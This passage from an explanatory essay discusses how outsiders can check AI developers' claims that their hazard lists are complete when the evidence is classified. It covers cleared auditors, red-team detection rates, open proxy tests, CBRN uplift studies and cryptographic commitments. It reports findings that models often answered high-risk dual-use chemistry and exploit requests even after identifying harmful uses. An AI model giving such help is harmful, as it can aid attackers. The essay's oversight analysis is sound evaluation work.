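In the last row, the team flags dangerous models no more often than safe ones, so its report is worthless. An outsider who knows only that "cleared experts found nothing" can't tell which row applies.

An agency can often release the detection rate when it can't release what the team found, because the rate describes the team rather than the weapon. Another group could measure the rate by testing the team on 20 cases with known hazards. If the team catches 16, the estimated rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. The remaining probability of a hazard is then between 0.7% and 5%, which is an imprecise but useful estimate.

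The share of planted hazards that the team finds will probably be higher than the share of new hazards it would find, since testers can only plant hazards that somebody already knows about. The team may also work harder if it knows it is being tested. An agency that wants a good score could plant easy cases, so the people who prepare the cases should not work for the agency.

A second clean report lowers the probability of a hazard further if the second team's mistakes are independent of the first's. With two independent teams that each detect 80% of hazards, the probability falls from 2.4% to about 0.5%. It stays at 2.4% if the second team misses exactly the hazards that the first team missed.

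### Auditors who answer to someone else

An auditor with a clearance can read the annex, compare it with the public claim, and check the referee's counts. The auditor might work for the legislature, for a permanent board like the one that oversees Pantex, or for one of the research centres in the Federation of American Scientists' proposal. Outsiders then have to trust the auditor's competence and honesty. The arrangement fails if the testing agency controls the auditor's budget, clearance or published findings.

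One protection is for the agency and the auditor to agree on the possible findings in advance. The auditor might have the right to publish one of three sentences: the public statement is accurate, it is inaccurate, or the agency did not provide enough access to judge. None of these contains a secret, and the third prevents the agency from hiding a refusal to cooperate.

A law signed in Illinois in July 2026 will require large AI developers to hire independent auditors for annual audits starting in 2028. It is the first in the US to do so, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York have similar laws that don't require independent audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything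 reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published under the law.

These audits are unlikely to cover classified evidence. The law places duties on the developer, but the federal government controls the evidence. A developer cannot legally show it to an auditor who lacks a clearance and a need to know. Illinois can't grant a federal clearance or order the NSA to share its files. An auditing firm might employ people who already have clearances, but a federal agency would still have to accept that a state audit gives them a need to know.

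The bill that became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets developers impose security rules on auditors, such as reading documents on the premises without taking notes. Rules like these should let an auditor examine trade secrets and dangerous but unclassified test results.

The audit is also limited to whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the hazard list is complete. But the audit report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so a careful auditor could record that some conclusions depended on classified evidence it had not seen. The auditor could also check that a review by people with clearance took place when the developer claimed, that managers acted on the advice, and that the developer quoted the government's sanitised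 statement correctly.

Illinois officials will see less than the auditor does, because the developer redacts the audit report before sending it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency (DLA Piper, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers must describe and justify the redactions in their transparency reports, as in California.

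Federal auditors would be more likely to see the classified information, because the federal government can give them clearances. The Illinois bill lets the state accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own if the federal rules require substantially equivalent audits. Executive Order 14409 would not currently qualify, because it does not require independent audits.

### What open tests can replace

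Researchers without clearances can run their own tests, and officials could help them interpret the results. Suppose an agency gives the same models an open test and a secret one, and finds that none of the 20 models that scored below 40% on the open test crossed the secret danger threshold. If the agency publishes this finding, a developer whose new model scores 30% on the open test has some reassurance without seeing any secret questions.

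The reassurance is limited, because even if 14% of such models were dangerous, a sample of 20 would contain none about one time in twenty. The relationship can also stop holding if developers train their models on the open test, or if new models become good at the dangerous tasks before the ordinary ones. Outsiders also have to trust the agency's account of the secret results.

Open tests also become less useful over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method to assess what benchmark results show about newer models, and found that many tasks were no longer informative. Recent improvements were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks. A cleared expert could tell whether those tasks are actually relevant.

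DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry test, shows what researchers can find without classified information. Its questions are ones a chemist might ask with good or bad intentions. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when a question had high risk and low benefit, but they did not. Models usually answered even when they had identified possible harmful uses.

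*CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of lower-risk requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attack works, but only 75.8% of higher-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate rose with the risk, but only from 3.8% to 12.8%. A developer can fix faults like these without access to classified information.

Neither test can show that its risk ratings are right. DualChem compares models' judgements with those of experts, who may have rated a question as harmless although it concerns the step at which a secret weapons programme failed. Officials could check the experts' ratings by having chemists with clearance rate the same 600 questions, then releasing only the correlation between the two sets. A high correlation would give outsiders a reason to rely on the uncleared experts' ratings. If it were low, outsiders would know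 not to rely on them, but not which questions had been misjudged.

Amazon's Threshold Exceedance framework is an attempt to measure uplift by rules that anyone can read. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes a study of 527 participants with little or no training in the relevant science. They planned imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. One group had only the internet, a second had an unreleased AI model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then used it to improve their plans. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

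Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. Amazon then trained the model against the problems it had found and updated its content filter. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Anyone can dispute the rules because they are public. For example, under them, a model that was excellent at improving plans but no help in starting them would not count as providing material uplift. The retest is also less reassuring than a new test would be, because Amazon had already trained the model on the kinds of help that the first test revealed.

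Like the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the study can substitute for classified evidence about novices, but not about state programmes or well-funded teams. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, the hypothetical attacker was one person with $7,500. Nobody carried out the plans, so the chances of success are experts' estimates. In the nuclear scenario, participants had to plan how to obtain nuclear material and smuggle it across a border, but not design a weapon, so the finding of no material uplift in the nuclear field does not apply to weapon design.

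### Checks that use cryptography

Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem. An inspector who watches a country dismantle its warheads must confirm that they are real without learning how they work. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. The inspector compares each warhead with a template, an object that both sides accept as genuine.

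The country being inspected loads two sets of detectors with a hidden "negative" of the template's radiation image. The inspector uses one set on the template and the other on the warhead. If an object matches the negative, its image cancels out the negative and all the detectors show the same count, which reveals nothing about the design. The country might try to cheat by loading one set with the negative of a fake warhead. But the inspector chooses at random which set to use on which object, so cheating has a 50% chance of failing in each round. It would go undetected through five rounds about 3% of the time (1 in 32).

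The protocol proves that an object matches a template, but it doesn't prove that the template is genuine. It can't be applied directly to a list of AI hazards, because no one has a complete list to use as a template. But reviewers sometimes need to know that two things are the same, such as the model an agency tested and the one the company released, or the benchmark an auditor approved and the one the agency used.

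An agency could publish a cryptographic hash of its secret hazard list on the day it finishes the list. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the string. Years later, an auditor with the file could use the hash to confirm that nobody had added a hazard after an accident, but not to judge whether the list was any good. The agency would have to add a long random number to the file before calculating the hash, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short list and check the guess against the hash.

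The US testing centre's research with OpenMined aims instead to keep the data, the model or the benchmark confidential during a test. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security as one possible reason for confidentiality. According to Executive Gov, the partners will use OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it.

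OpenMined's software is open source, so outsiders can inspect it for faults. They would still need evidence that the agency was running the version they inspected. The announcement describes a research agreement, not a finished system for classified tests. Even a perfect system would only guarantee that the agency had calculated the score correctly. The score would still be misleading if the questions were all about melting hushglass.

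### How to word a completeness claim

A developer that has used some of these methods should describe them when it claims that its hazard list is complete. "Government experts reviewed our analysis and found no gaps" leaves out almost everything a reader needs. For hushglass, a better claim might be:

> We looked for ways version 3 of our model could help someone make, repair or use hushglass, and we believe our hazard log contains all the important ones. Entries 1 to 34 rest on published sources. The remaining entries, and all the danger thresholds, rest on classified evidence held by the Materials Agency. A team from the Audit Office, which took no part in the analysis, read that evidence in March. In an earlier trial, this team found 16 of 20 planted hazards. Nobody has examined what several copies of the model could do together. We will withdraw this claim if we give the model new tools,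 if the agency tells us that its evidence has changed, or if anyone identifies an important hazard missing from the log.

The reader learns which part of the claim depends on secrets, who checked that part, and how reliable the checkers were. She also learns that the thresholds are secret even for the hazards in the public entries, so she can't judge those entries on her own. In the sentence about several copies of the model, the developer acknowledges a known gap.

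People without clearance can help identify when the conditions for withdrawing the claim have been met. Anyone can notice that the model has new tools or suggest a missing hazard. If a sceptic asks about cooling in sand, the developer can pass the question to the agency without answering it. If the agency has overlooked sand, the developer must withdraw the claim, but doing so the next day would reveal that the sceptic was right. The agency should therefore collect suggestions and review them at fixed intervals, so that nobody can connect a withdrawal with one question, unless a hazard is so urgent that waiting would be more dangerous than the leak.

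### Do counts and verdicts leak secrets?

Officials may object that publishing even a number can reveal classified information. If an agency updates its count of secret hazards every week, and the count rises just after a scientist publishes a paper, foreign intelligence services will search that paper for the hazard. Outsiders can also work out a secret threshold from repeated verdicts on what exceeds it.

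The agency has good reason to limit how often it publishes figures and how detailed they are, because they can reveal classified information. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, though that bit can be important. "Did the experts change the tests?" is much safer to answer than "Did they add questions on cooling?" The agency can also publish one total for several fields, or round its figures.

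Rounding makes the estimate less precise, however. In the capture–recapture example, an agency that rounds to the nearest ten would report the overlap as 20 instead of 24. A reader would know only that it was between 15 and 24, so the estimated number of hazards could be anything from 50 to 80, even if the other two figures were exact. If the exact figure is too revealing to publish, the agency can show it to a cleared auditor and let the auditor publish a conclusion.

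The agency should decide what it will publish before it knows the results. Otherwise it can publish a detection rate of 90% but withhold one of 30%, citing security. Withholding figures also reveals information if the agency publishes only good results, because readers soon learn that a missing figure means a bad result.

### Does cleared review only move the trust?

A sceptic who doesn't trust the NSA may also distrust an auditor cleared by the same government. Adding more cleared auditors to check the first would still not let the public see the evidence.

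People without clearance always have to trust someone, but trusting two bodies is safer than trusting one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a testing agency and an auditor would each let a serious omission stand in one case out of ten. If their failures are unrelated, both would let it stand in one case out of a hundred. If they report to the same official or rely on the same mistaken intelligence, the figure may be close to one in ten. A reviewer should therefore ask who appoints the auditor and where its information comes from before asking how many auditors there are.

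The public also has to trust the auditor, but for a smaller task than it trusts the agency with. It has to believe that the agency understands weapons, knows who is trying to build them and has told the truth, while the auditor may only have to confirm that a published sentence matches a secret file. Outsiders can eventually check the auditor's record if the agency declassifies old annexes once they are harmless. They could compare each annex with what the agency and the auditor had said about it, and use a hash published at the time to confirm that nobody had since changed the annex.

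This would work best for cyber tests, because their details stop being sensitive soonest. An annex on nuclear weapons might stay classified for decades, since its contents would still help someone build a bomb.
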